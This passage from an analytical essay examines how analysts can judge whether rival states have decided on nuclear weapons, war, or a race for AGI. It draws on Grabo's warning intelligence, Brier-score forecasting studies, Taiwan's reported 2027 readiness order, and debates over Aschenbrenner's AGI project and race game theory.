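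On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint the Supreme Leader, also called withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a stronger deterrent an "inevitable necessity", Sözcü's *ABD'nin başlattığı savaş, kabusunu gerçeğe dönüştürüyor* reports. This was not a decision to leave the treaty or to build a bomb. Azernews' *Is Iran preparing to leave NPT or using nuclear ambiguity* offers two explanations. The clerics may be trying to frighten Washington into negotiating, or Iran may have spent decades building the means for a bomb while keeping the final choice open. Both could be true, since a threat is more effective when the government can carry it out.

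Iranian officials had earlier hinted at a conditional plan. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would have to change its doctrine if its existence was in danger. American officials saw no order to build a weapon in the months after the strikes of June 2025. Perhaps Khamenei didn't think the condition had been met, or perhaps Kharrazi was making a threat with no plan behind it. Khamenei's son has not said publicly whether the ruling against nuclear weapons still holds. By mid-November, with the war in its ninth month, he had not appeared in public since he was wounded, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump administration debates targeting top Iranian leaders to end war*. American officials were debating whether to kill more of Iran's leaders. Killing them would make even a good estimate of their intentions obsolete.

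### Why some programmes need a decision

Cost explains part of the difference. Stalin and Roosevelt had to take steel, electricity and skilled people away from a war or a ruined economy, and only a head of government can do that. MIRV was also expensive, but it needed no comparable decision because the Navy and the Air Force were going to buy new missiles anyway. Whether a programme needs such a decision seems to depend on whether an existing organisation can pay for the next step from its current budget.

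For the same reason, the best way to separate the cases is probably by whether a programme needed new institutions. Beria's committee, the Manhattan Project and China's nuclear ministry all had to be created, which left dated papers. French and Indian officials already had atomic commissions with their own money, laboratories and access to the prime minister, so they could go a long way by slightly expanding their existing work. Britain falls in between, since it was building up an atomic establishment before ministers formally agreed on the bomb.

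Civilian uses help a programme to grow without a decision because people who disagree about the bomb can agree on them. A French deputy could vote for Marcoule in 1952 because he wanted electricity, and Shastri could approve a study of peaceful nuclear explosions in India. Iranians who disagree about the bomb have likewise been able to agree on centrifuges. Enriching uranium to 60 percent is physically the same work as enriching it further, so neither the engineers nor a foreign intelligence service can identify a machine that makes the programme military.

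Secrecy is weak evidence of a decision, because a secret programme can have a very clear one behind it or hardly any. Tight secrecy usually takes an order from the top, such as Stalin's decree, and it pulls people out of their normal jobs, which a rival may notice. But it also lets a few people carry on without colleagues who might insist on deciding whether to build the weapon, as when Attlee left out Dalton and Cripps.

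These patterns come from a handful of cases, and some of the difference between them may reflect how well decisions were recorded. France might look more like Britain if someone had taken proper minutes of Mendès France's meeting in December 1954.

Even the gradual nuclear programmes eventually reached a step that no official would take alone. Testing a bomb would reveal it to the world, so Guillaumat's engineers needed Gaillard's signature and Ramanna's team at Trombay had to go back to Indira Gandhi. A foreign intelligence service that had missed every earlier sign could still watch for that request. The developers of MIRV faced no such step, because the armed forces routinely test-fired new missiles.

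## What can be estimated about a rival who has not decided

On 12 October 1950, Mao halted the army he had ordered into Korea. A spy in his office that day could not have told Washington whether China would fight, but he could have reported several facts relevant to that question. American analysts could have worked out some of them without a spy.

| What an analyst could estimate | In Beijing on 12 October 1950 | What Washington had to go on |
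|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep an American army away from the Chinese border | Chinese diplomacy and newspapers |
| Disposition | Mao was readier than many of his colleagues to take a large risk for this | His record in the civil war, but little about the colleagues |
| Conditional plan | Fight if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, a plan now suspended | Zhou Enlai's warning of 3 October, which he gave two days before the leadership agreed to fight |
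| Preparations | About a quarter of a million men near the border since the summer | Reports of the build-up |
| Awaited event | Whether Soviet aircraft would protect the Chinese troops | Probably nothing |

Most of this made Chinese intervention more likely, though none of it amounts to an intention to fight that week. An analyst could have learned from the last row which news could change the forecast.

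### Reading decisions from preparations

Preparations are usually the easiest of the five rows for foreigners to see. Cynthia Grabo spent most of the Cold War on the American staffs that watched for signs of attack. Her book *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo 2002), shortened from a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s, explains how to infer what a rival's leaders have decided from what the rival does.

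She started from the rule that "actions flow from decisions, not decisions from actions". If an army moves to a border, somebody at the top has already decided something. She therefore disliked the stock sentence that a deployment increases the enemy's ability to attack "if he should decide to do so". An analyst who writes this will be right whatever happens, and the minister who reads it will think he has plenty of time. She also disliked the phrase "keeping his options open", because analysts can use it to dismiss any preparation. She wanted them to ask which options the rival had left.

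Her method begins with a chronology. The analyst lists every unusual event by the date it happened, which may be weeks before it was reported. If the list shows that a rival changed the tone of its propaganda in the same week that it secretly began calling up reservists, the two events probably have a common cause, and a leadership meeting shortly before is a good candidate. The analyst then has a rough date for a decision and, from the kinds of action that followed, some idea of what it was. Military and political events belong in the same list because in most dictatorships the same few people order both.

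Grabo also warns that leaders often decide in stages, and may settle firmly on an objective while still trying different ways to reach it. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet leaders were plainly determined to stop the reforms in Czechoslovakia, and they tried one form of pressure after another. Grabo took the number of attempts as a rough measure of how serious the leaders were, though an observer could have mistaken the attempts for indecision. She thought that so many attempts made an invasion more likely if everything else failed. Soviet troops invaded on the night of 20 August.

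To judge whether a rival will use force, she suggests five questions.

1. Are the leaders committed to the objective?
2. Could force achieve it, at least in part?
3. Do they have the forces to succeed, or are they building them?
4. Have the other options run out?
5. Is the risk low, or at least tolerable?

An attack is likely if the answer to all five questions is a firm yes, and each no makes it less likely. Grabo answers yes to all five for the Soviet Union in August 1968 and, a little less firmly, for Israel in June 1967. For the Soviet Union during its 1969 border crisis with China, she gives a firm yes only to the first question, and that crisis did not become a war.

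These questions suit an undecided rival because an analyst can answer them without knowing whether the leader has decided. The answers to the last two can change within weeks, so the analyst can monitor them.

### Where the method fails

Grabo's rule is true, but the decision behind a deployment may only be a decision to be able to act. China's leaders decided to assemble an army in July 1950 but did not agree to use it until October. An analyst who assumed that the build-up began with a decision to fight would have been right that China would fight, but he would have dated the decision about three months early. That mistake matters little to a general preparing for an attack, but it could lead a diplomat to give up trying to prevent one because he thinks the decision has already been made.

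The method also requires analysts to assume from the start that the enemy may be preparing for something. Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, quotes a colleague's account in which the enemy decides to attack, plans the preparations, and carries them out. Analysts see fragments of the preparations, reconstruct the plan from them, and infer the decision. Without the initial assumption, they would not count a convoy of lorries as a preparation. The colleague added that nothing can be a valid indication of what "does not exist in reality".

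In July 1968 some American analysts thought it would be irrational for Moscow to invade Czechoslovakia, so they were inclined to read its troop movements as more pressure. An analyst watching a rival who is hedging can make the opposite error and read every movement as a step in an attack that nobody has chosen. He should check whether each new report fits a decision to attack better than it fits hedging. A report that lorries have moved doesn't help him tell the two apart if the rival would have moved them either way.

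The five questions also assume a rival who calculates rationally. Grabo admits that they would not have predicted the Soviet missiles in Cuba, because the risk was extremely high and Khrushchev misjudged it. When leaders may be acting irrationally, she suggests asking whether they are obsessed enough with the goal to ignore the odds, and whether they are building up every force they can. This advice is sensible, but an analyst can use it only if he already suspects irrationality.

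Timing is even harder to estimate. Grabo cites the historian Barton Whaley's count of 162 military operations with a planned date, of which about 51 percent began on that date, 44 percent late and 5 percent early. Hitler is said to have postponed his attack on western Europe 29 times between November 1939 and May 1940. Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence, told the Dutch about nearly every date and postponement. In May he gave them the right date a week ahead, but they did not even put their army on alert.

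Grabo found that evidence of an attack often gets worse as the attack gets closer, although many officials expect it to improve. The large movements of troops and supplies may end weeks before the attack, and the remaining steps, such as issuing ammunition and final orders, are easy to hide.

### How much of the error is the analyst's fault?

If a forecast about an undecided rival proves wrong, the analyst may have reasoned badly, or may have reasoned well about something that could have gone either way. A scoring rule from weather forecasting can, in principle, distinguish these two cases.

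The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast, given as a probability from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

Suppose a leader will attack his neighbour only if a third country stays out. The third country hasn't decided, and there is a 30 percent chance that it will stay out. One analyst, who has read all the leader's papers and understands the situation perfectly, puts the chance of an attack at 30 percent. Her colleague, who knows that the leader has signed no order, puts it at 5 percent.

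| Forecast | Score if he attacks (30% chance) | Score if he doesn't (70% chance) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.3 × 0.9025 + 0.7 × 0.0025 = 0.2725 |

The analyst who says 0.30 expects an error of 0.21 even though she has made no mistake. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

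*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first part depends only on the situation, and here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second part is zero for an analyst who states the true chance. For her colleague it is (0.05 − 0.30)² = 0.0625, which is due to the error in his estimate. He would have done better on average by admitting that he knew nothing and saying 0.5.

The late-decision argument cannot excuse the 0.0625, and it can excuse the 0.21 only while the third country remains undecided. If that country had already decided, a spy in its capital could have removed the uncertainty.

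A single crisis is a bad test of either analyst. If the leader doesn't attack, which is 70 percent likely, the careless analyst beats his colleague, 0.0025 to 0.09, and their minister may promote the wrong one. Over twenty separate crises of this kind, the better analyst would have the better total about nine times in ten. In real crises nobody knows the true chance, so the only way to find out whether analysts are any good is to score many of their forecasts.

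### What 1,514 Canadian forecasts showed

Intelligence services rarely keep such scores, partly because their analysts seldom attach numerical probabilities to their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined the work of 15 analysts who did. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, they gave most of their forecasts a probability on a nine-step scale. These numbers were left out of the finished reports that officials read and appeared only in internal versions.

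Two experts from outside the division then established what had happened. As a check, both judged the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90 percent of them. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were plain forecasts. Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts without a number, forecasts with an unclear outcome, and a few others, which left 1,514.

Some of these were forecasts about decisions. In one published example, an analyst gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would "make a strategic decision to launch an offensive war" within six months.

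The average Brier score was 0.074. Someone who gave the overall frequency of the predicted events as every forecast would have scored 0.240. About 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent, and senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. But the analysts were too cautious. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, and Mandel and Barnes reduced this to about 5 by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75 percent to 90.

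Mandel and Barnes attribute 0.016 of the 0.074 to the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, an error similar to the careless analyst's 0.0625. The other 0.058 is harder to assign. Some of it came from events that nobody could have predicted, and some probably came from failing to distinguish cases that a better analyst would have separated.

Leaving out the vague forecasts made little difference. When Mandel and Barnes included them, counting words such as "could" and "might" as 50 percent, the average rose only to 0.097.

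A more serious worry is that the questions may have been easy. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) note that 96 percent of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and that more than half earned a nearly perfect score. The experts also rated each question's difficulty after the outcome was known, which tends to make hard questions look easy. Tetlock and Mellers add that the Brier score treats every miss alike, so an analyst who was wrong only once, about the Third World War, would have an excellent average. Likewise, if one crisis in 200 ends in a surprise attack, an analyst who always says there is no chance of one will have an average Brier score of 0.005.

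A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covers 3,622 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely", of which 2,013 could be converted to numbers and scored. The forecasts were again accurate but too cautious. Those among the reports' most important judgments were as good as the rest, which counts against the idea that easy topics explain the result.

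About 15 percent of the judgments in the first study were conditional, in the form "if X happens, Y is likely", and Mandel and Barnes did not score them. These are the forecasts an analyst would most want to make about an undecided rival whose leader has a conditional plan. The study is good evidence that analysts can predict political events some months ahead, but it does not test whether they can say what a leader would do in a situation that never arises.

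Access to classified information may matter less for such forecasts than one might expect. Tetlock and Mellers led the group that won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. Their best teams, made up of volunteers without classified information, scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar time frames. A Washington Post columnist reported that forecasts from the tournament had beaten the American intelligence agencies' own, but this is weaker evidence than a published comparison.

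### Taiwan and the order to be ready by 2027

American officials have said for years that Xi Jinping told China's armed forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027, the centenary of their founding. Beijing has never publicly confirmed the order. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in February 2023 that the order did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year, but people in Washington still came to talk about the date as a deadline for war.

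If the reports are right, Xi has decided what he wants his forces to be able to do. A reader with full access in Beijing would find the order and the budgets and exercises that follow from it, and could report them as a secret. But he might find no intention to attack. In March 2026 the American agencies judged that China had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timeline, which is consistent with this. They also thought, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times, that Beijing preferred to get Taiwan without force. A minister can learn more about the risk from their list of what Beijing would weigh, including the chance of American intervention, than from the year 2027.

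The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan as unlikely before 2028* (2026), a Reuters story of 1 October, cites two serving American officials, a former official and another person who knew their thinking, all anonymous. They said an invasion before 2028 looked increasingly unlikely, although Xi had not withdrawn the order to be ready.

One reason was that the armed forces had probably achieved less in 2025 than they meant to, because Xi was purging their commanders. Only two active members, one of them Xi, remain on the seven-seat commission that runs the armed forces. The other reason was that Beijing was waiting for Taiwan's 2028 presidential election, which some Chinese officials hope will produce a government that is easier to deal with. If the Democratic Progressive Party wins a fourth term, and especially if Lai Ching-te stays president, the Americans expected Beijing to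 consider force more seriously. They disagreed about whether Beijing would also wait for the American election that year. Three of the four thought it might, but one official said Beijing saw little difference between the two American parties on Taiwan.

An analyst can estimate the risk of an attack under each outcome of an awaited event. Suppose, for illustration, that Lai's party has an even chance of winning an election, and that the risk of an attack in the following year is 10 percent if it wins and 2 percent if it loses. The estimate before the election is then 6 percent. The morning after, it becomes 10 or 2 percent, although nobody in Beijing has decided anything overnight. The earlier estimate was not wrong, but the analyst should have given the minister all three numbers so that the minister would know to revisit the risk after the election.

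Applying Grabo's five questions leads to a similar estimate. China's leaders are committed to getting the island, but one of the officials told Reuters that "way too many pieces" were still missing for such a difficult operation. A government that is waiting for an election also believes it still has political options. A change in that belief would be a better warning than the arrival of 2027.

The purges are more ambiguous than the officials' account suggests. They may have left the armed forces unready, but Xi may also be removing commanders he does not trust to fight, which would delay an attack while making him more willing to order one later. The absence of a war by the end of 2027 would not disprove the reports of a readiness order, because the order never set a date for an attack.

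### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Other governments can still influence an undecided leader, which is good for the country under threat but bad for its analysts' forecasting records. Suppose the third country in the Brier example is the analyst's own. Her minister reads that there is a 30 percent chance of an attack, asks why, and learns that the leader will attack only if their country stays out. He announces that it will intervene, and the leader decides not to attack. The analyst has helped to prevent a war, but she gets a worse score than the colleague who said 5 percent.

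A settled plan can also change because of a warning. Grabo notes that commanders have moved attacks earlier or later simply because they thought the enemy had learned the date. Russia may likewise have changed the date of its attack on Ukraine after the United States forecast it for 16 February 2022, but the evidence that could settle this is in Moscow.

Unfortunately, this lets forecasters excuse any false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers describe two defences forecasters use: the event almost happened, or it will still happen later. They do not think these defences are always bad. If China and Japan go a year without a fatal clash in the East China Sea, a forecaster who gave a clash a high probability may have been right about how close they came to one. But an analyst who claims to have prevented an attack should be able to point to evidence from the rival's side, such as a plan its leaders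 dropped or postponed after hearing the warning.

It would help to give a separate forecast from the start for each choice our government might make, for example 30 percent if it stays silent and 5 percent if it promises to intervene. The service could score only the forecast for the choice the government made, so it would need many such cases before it knew how good its conditional forecasts were.

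Warnings can also make an attack more likely. In May 1938, reports that German troops were gathering near Czechoslovakia led Prague to call up reservists, and Britain and France to caution Berlin. The reports were mostly wrong. According to a draft directive of 20 May, written in Hitler's name, he did not intend to attack Czechoslovakia in the near future unless something provoked him or offered an opportunity. When no attack came, foreign newspapers reported that he had backed down. On 30 May he signed a new version that called the destruction of Czechoslovakia his unalterable decision. He had wanted to destroy the country anyway, so historians disagree about how much the humiliation mattered, but the warnings may have helped him form an intention he did not yet have.

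Warnings that seem to fail can also make later ones easier to dismiss. For at least a year before June 1950, Washington received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular date. Grabo suspects that North Korean or Soviet intelligence planted many of them. When another report arrived, this time of an attack in June, nobody gave it more weight than the rest. Grabo thinks there was no reason to, given how unreliable the sources were.

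### Can great powers read each other's intentions?

Sebastian Rosato thinks governments should not expect much from any of these methods. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions and will therefore keep competing. He summarised the argument in *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief for the journal *International Security*.

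Rosato defines intentions as a state's plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the state's current intentions, and they have reasons to mislead. An aggressor wants to look peaceful so that its victims relax, while a peaceful state may want to look dangerous to deter attack. Future intentions are even harder to know, because someone who had read every current plan correctly still would not know what a new leader would want, or what the same leader would do after a new alliance or weapon changed the situation.

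Charles Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen answered Rosato in an exchange published as *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Each had already defended at length a way of judging other states' intentions that Rosato rejects.

Glaser argues that a state that only wants to be safe can show it by limiting its forces or by buying weapons better suited to defence than attack, because a state bent on conquest would sacrifice a lot by doing so. Rosato answers that great powers need both kinds of weapon, and that delegates at the World Disarmament Conference in 1932 could not agree which weapons were offensive and which were defensive. Mearsheimer (2019), another realist, also denies that states can meaningfully signal their intentions to each other.

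Kydd argues that a reassuring gesture must be large enough that an aggressor would not make it, but not so large that a peaceful state would be afraid to. One of his main cases is Mikhail Gorbachev, who promised in December 1988 to cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. Rosato replies that great powers have seldom shown restraint on this scale. That is true, but it shows only that such evidence is rare, not that foreign governments were wrong to draw conclusions from it when it came.

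Haas argues that leaders who share an ideology tend to see one another as less threatening, and Owen argues that liberal democracies come to trust one another. Rosato offers the First World War as a counterexample, since Germany fought four other powers that he counts as liberal: Britain, France, Italy and the United States. This example depends on calling imperial Germany liberal, although its parliament could not dismiss the government. Rosato argues more convincingly that elected leaders can often persuade the public to support a war, because they know more than the voters and control what the voters hear.

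Rosato has a further argument when intentions are unformed. If a rival has no plan for the years ahead, nobody can be confident about what that plan will be, however good their spies are. Even a Soviet agent who had read every American paper on Korea in May 1950 should not have been confident about what Truman would do.

Rosato's brief says that "only states know their own intentions", but a leader who hasn't decided doesn't know them either, which weakens part of his case. Foreigners are then at less of a disadvantage than he suggests, since much of what will shape the decision, such as an election in Taiwan, happens in public. The things his critics study, including weapons, gestures and ideology, are mostly evidence of dispositions, which exist before any plan does. Such evidence might move an estimate from 30 percent to 10 without making anyone confident. Rosato asks whether great powers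 can be confident, but governments usually have to act with much less certainty than that.

He could reply that when a country's survival is at stake, a 10 percent chance of attack is enough to arm against, and that if both sides reason this way they will end up in an arms race. This is probably his best argument, and it explains why Washington and Beijing would compete even if neither planned to fight. But he goes further and calls great-power conflict in Asia "destiny", arguing that neither government can say or do much to reassure the other. If nobody can know what Beijing will intend in ten years, that includes whether it will intend war, which will depend partly on what Washington does in the meantime.

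## What would count as a decision to race for AGI

Analysts judging whether a rival has decided to invade know what they are looking for, because an invasion is easy to recognise. A race for AGI is vaguer, and people who say that a state has "decided to race" could mean any of five things.

| What the state might do | Who would decide | How it could happen without anyone meaning to race |
|---|---|---|
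| Adopt AGI as a stated goal | A head of government, or the officials who draft a national strategy | A drafter borrows an ambitious phrase for a plan about using AI in factories and hospitals |
| Fund a central AGI project | The President and Congress in Washington, the Communist Party leadership in Beijing | Leaders want one careful project in place of several careless ones |
| Take control of private laboratories or their computing power | A head of government, using defence or emergency law | The government steps in after a theft or an accident |
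| Relax safety limits | Legislators, regulators and the companies themselves | Companies lobby against the rules because they are expensive |
| Refuse a mutual slowdown | A head of government who has received an offer | He thinks the rival would cheat, or nobody gets round to answering |

A government's stated goals can mislead people about whether it has decided to race for AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese plan that uses it may not refer to what an American reader has in mind. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, said that winning the AI race meant the world running on American technology. A government could pursue that goal without trying to build AGI.

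A central project is also an ambiguous sign, because a government might set one up to go more slowly. Some people want to merge the American laboratories partly so that they stop competing with one another and can more easily delay a dangerous system. A spy who discovered such a project would still have to find out whether it was meant to speed up development or slow it down.

Relaxing safety limits is evidence of a race only if officials do it in order to win, and they sometimes say that this is their reason. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system may pursue goals its makers did not intend. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes his statement as an example of race thinking. The motive is very clear, but Hegseth was talking about military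 AI, not AGI.

A refusal to slow down is easy to date if someone has formally proposed an agreement to do so. The motive may still be unclear, since a leader who wants a slowdown might refuse because they doubt that anyone could verify it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls verification a key issue for any such agreement, along with whether states would accept the monitoring it required.

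None of the five is a race for AGI by itself. A state races when it makes a sustained effort to reach AGI before its rivals, at the expense of other aims. To decide to race, its leaders would have to choose both to try to get there first and to give up something for it, such as safety, money or better relations with the rival.

### Can a state race without meaning to?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines someone as racing to AGI if their actions on advanced AI are "primarily driven" by the goal of speeding up their own work to reach AGI before others. Because this definition depends on motive, it seems to rule out racing by accident.

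One person can have a primary motive for a decision, but it is hard to say what "primarily" drives a government when its policy has many authors. One official may support a huge data centre because it will bring jobs to her region, while a general wants better targeting software and a third official wants to beat China. They can all vote for the data centre, just as the supporters of the multiple-warhead missile backed the same hardware for different reasons.

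The word also allows for degrees. Beating China might be a minor reason for a country's AI policy one year and the main reason four years later, without anyone having decided on the change. So even on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, a state could begin to race without a decision, though it could not go on for long without some officials intending to win.

### The case for a single decision

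The best-known picture of a state entering the race is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity.

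In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar project its top recommendation. MeriTalk reported that the commission wanted Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. If Congress had voted to fund it, there would have been little doubt about when the United States decided to race.

The argument that a race must begin with a decision of this kind has five steps.

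1. Reaching AGI first will take more money, chips and electricity than private companies can provide.
2. It will take secrecy that companies cannot enforce.
3. It will take legal power to merge competing companies or commandeer their computers.
4. Only a country's top leaders can supply these things.
5. So the race will begin with a decision by those leaders, which a good enough source could discover.

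The claim about money is the weakest now, because American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. It could become true later, because Aschenbrenner expected a single computing cluster to cost a trillion dollars, and investors might not pay for that without government help.

Secrecy is a better reason. Aschenbrenner thinks the need for it alone requires a government project, because no private company could keep out Chinese intelligence. Researchers would need strict vetting and constant monitoring, and would have less freedom to leave. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a year-long study of how to set up and secure such a project, calls it almost certain that Chinese spies have penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, a government that wanted a secret lead would have to impose controls that employees would notice.

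But much of the secrecy can develop earlier and for other reasons. Aschenbrenner himself observed in 2024 that companies had stopped publishing their most important algorithms, which protected their business. A laboratory that takes on defence work will also need staff with security clearances. After a few years of this, laboratories could be fairly secretive before any leader had thought about a race.

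Legal power is the best of the three reasons. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that an American president might use the Defense Production Act, which lets him control the supply of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By claiming most of the computing power, the government could in effect ban the largest training runs outside its own project without nationalising any company. Such an order would be signed and dated, but a president might first use the Act to reserve chips for one urgent military job and extend the order later.

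The last step does not quite follow, even if the others hold. A president might approve money one year, security rules the next, and an order about chips the year after, without considering whether the country should race. Roosevelt also approved the atomic bomb project in stages, but by late 1942 his papers would have shown that the stages were meant to produce a bomb.

### Is AGI more like the bomb or like electricity?

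Aschenbrenner assumes that governments will treat AGI as they treated nuclear weapons. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* answers that armies depend just as heavily on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, and that governments mostly buy these from private firms, often without being the largest customer. On this view, nationalising an industry is expensive, and a state can keep its secrets and its technical lead without doing so.

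Aschenbrenner replies that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be too powerful to leave to a chief executive. A company that had it might be able to overthrow the government. This is a good reason to expect the state to intervene eventually, if the technology turns out as he predicts. But officials may not see the danger until the companies have done most of the work of developing the technology.

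His own version of the project also looks less like a single decision on closer reading. He doesn't expect the government to nationalise the laboratories, and thinks their relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's. Boeing became a defence company over many contracts, and an AI laboratory could too. An AGI project "in some form" might then exist without anyone being able to say when it began.

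By early October 2026 the American government had not merged the laboratories or moved their researchers to a secure site. Rendall and colleagues wrote that month that it was "far from clear" that the United States and China were racing, since the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race were missing. This does not yet refute Aschenbrenner, who thought the mood in Washington would change in about 2026 or 2027 and the project would start soon afterwards.

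### The case for gradual emergence

People who expect a race to emerge gradually start from the fact that companies are already racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage arguing that the actual race to AGI is among companies, most of them American. A government could join such a race by helping its own companies, for example with cheap land, faster permits for power stations or large defence contracts. It could also offer any of these for the sake of jobs or growth.

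AI systems have both civilian and military uses, so officials rarely have to say whether they are buying a weapon. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compared AI to the combustion engine and electricity, and predicted that the line between its civilian and military uses would be blurry. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an enemy's. A government that enriches uranium eventually has to choose between a power station and a bomb, but one that develops more capable models may never face a similar choice.

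The race also has no agreed end point. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI is temporary because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. OpenAI had revealed little about its methods, but its competitors now knew that the approach worked. If this is typical, a government can always find a reason to spend a little more, even after a success.

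Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race needs a defined goal, and say there is no such thing as a GDP race. They think the goal of an AI race could be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate the world. Arbel and Tokson reply in effect that a state could make such a lead last only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling it, which is not what most people mean by winning.

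The disagreement affects what a spy could find. Leaders who want a decisive advantage can write that goal into a plan with dates and a budget, while those who only want to stay ahead could approve the same spending each year without planning beyond the next model.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a state should minimise regulation because outrunning its adversary matters more than anything else. In 2024, for example, opponents of a Californian bill to require safety testing warned that it would help China take the lead. A legislator who accepts this reasoning may think he is voting only on one bill. After twenty such votes, his country may have given up a good deal of safety for speed, though no one proposed that trade as a whole.

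### Talking a race into existence

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of calling AI development a race. They worried that the language alone could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely.

People can claim that a rival has decided to race for AGI without enough evidence. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace, according to a *New Yorker* report retold by Transformer. One of the officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch. An intelligence service should be especially careful with reports of a rival's decision from people who would profit if it were true.

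False reports can also become true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to examine how. Each of two states can race or hold back. In the version that favours racing, each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

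Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this exaggerates the prize, because the loser might steal or sabotage the winner's system, and the winner might lose control of it. They reduce the value of racing alone to 3 and of a mutual race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is correct only in a strict sense. With the new numbers, if its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and a state that sees even a small chance of its rival racing should race. Restraint is safe only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint.

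Suppose racing alone is worth 2.5, and a state thinks its rival will race with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 3(1 − *p*), while racing is worth 2.5(1 − *p*) + *p*, so racing is better only if *p* is greater than one third. Suppose also that the rival has no plan to race, but lobbyists have persuaded the state's government that there is a 40 percent chance it will. The government starts racing, and the rival sees this, raises its own estimate, and races too.

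The figures are invented, but they show how two states could end up racing when neither wanted to at first. Arbel and Tokson describe the same process without the arithmetic, as a belief that comes true because people act on it. But both governments in the game choose to race once their fears are high enough. The argument about rhetoric therefore helps explain why leaders might decide to race, but gives weaker support to the claim that they could race without deciding.

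Some of the papers that warn about race rhetoric share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the study behind Transformer's article, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worked on both the 2025 and the 2026 papers against racing. This overlap doesn't affect whether the papers' argument is sound.

### Dating a race by a threshold

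If a race emerges gradually, a historian may want to date it by choosing a measure and a threshold. One possible measure is the share of a country's most powerful AI computers used for tasks set by the state. That share might, for example, double every year.

| Year | State-directed share | Why it rose that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | Military laboratories rent time on commercial machines |
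| 2 | 10 percent | The intelligence agencies start using them for translation |
| 3 | 20 percent | Ministries want better protection after a cyberattack |
| 4 | 40 percent | Chips run short, and defence orders get priority |
| 5 | 80 percent | Companies that have borrowed too much sell the state long contracts |

A historian who thinks the race began when the state's share passed 25 percent will date it to year four, while one who prefers 50 percent will date it to year five. They can agree on every fact and still disagree about the date, because nothing in the table makes one threshold better than the other. There need not have been a decision to race in any year, since each increase had its own reason and perhaps a different minister responsible for it.

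The same figures could also have come from a very early decision. If the country's leader had secretly approved a plan in year one to double the share annually until the state directed nearly everything, a full-access reader would have found an intention when the share was only 5 percent. An investigator could tell the two histories apart by checking whether papers from year two gave the figure for year five and its purpose.

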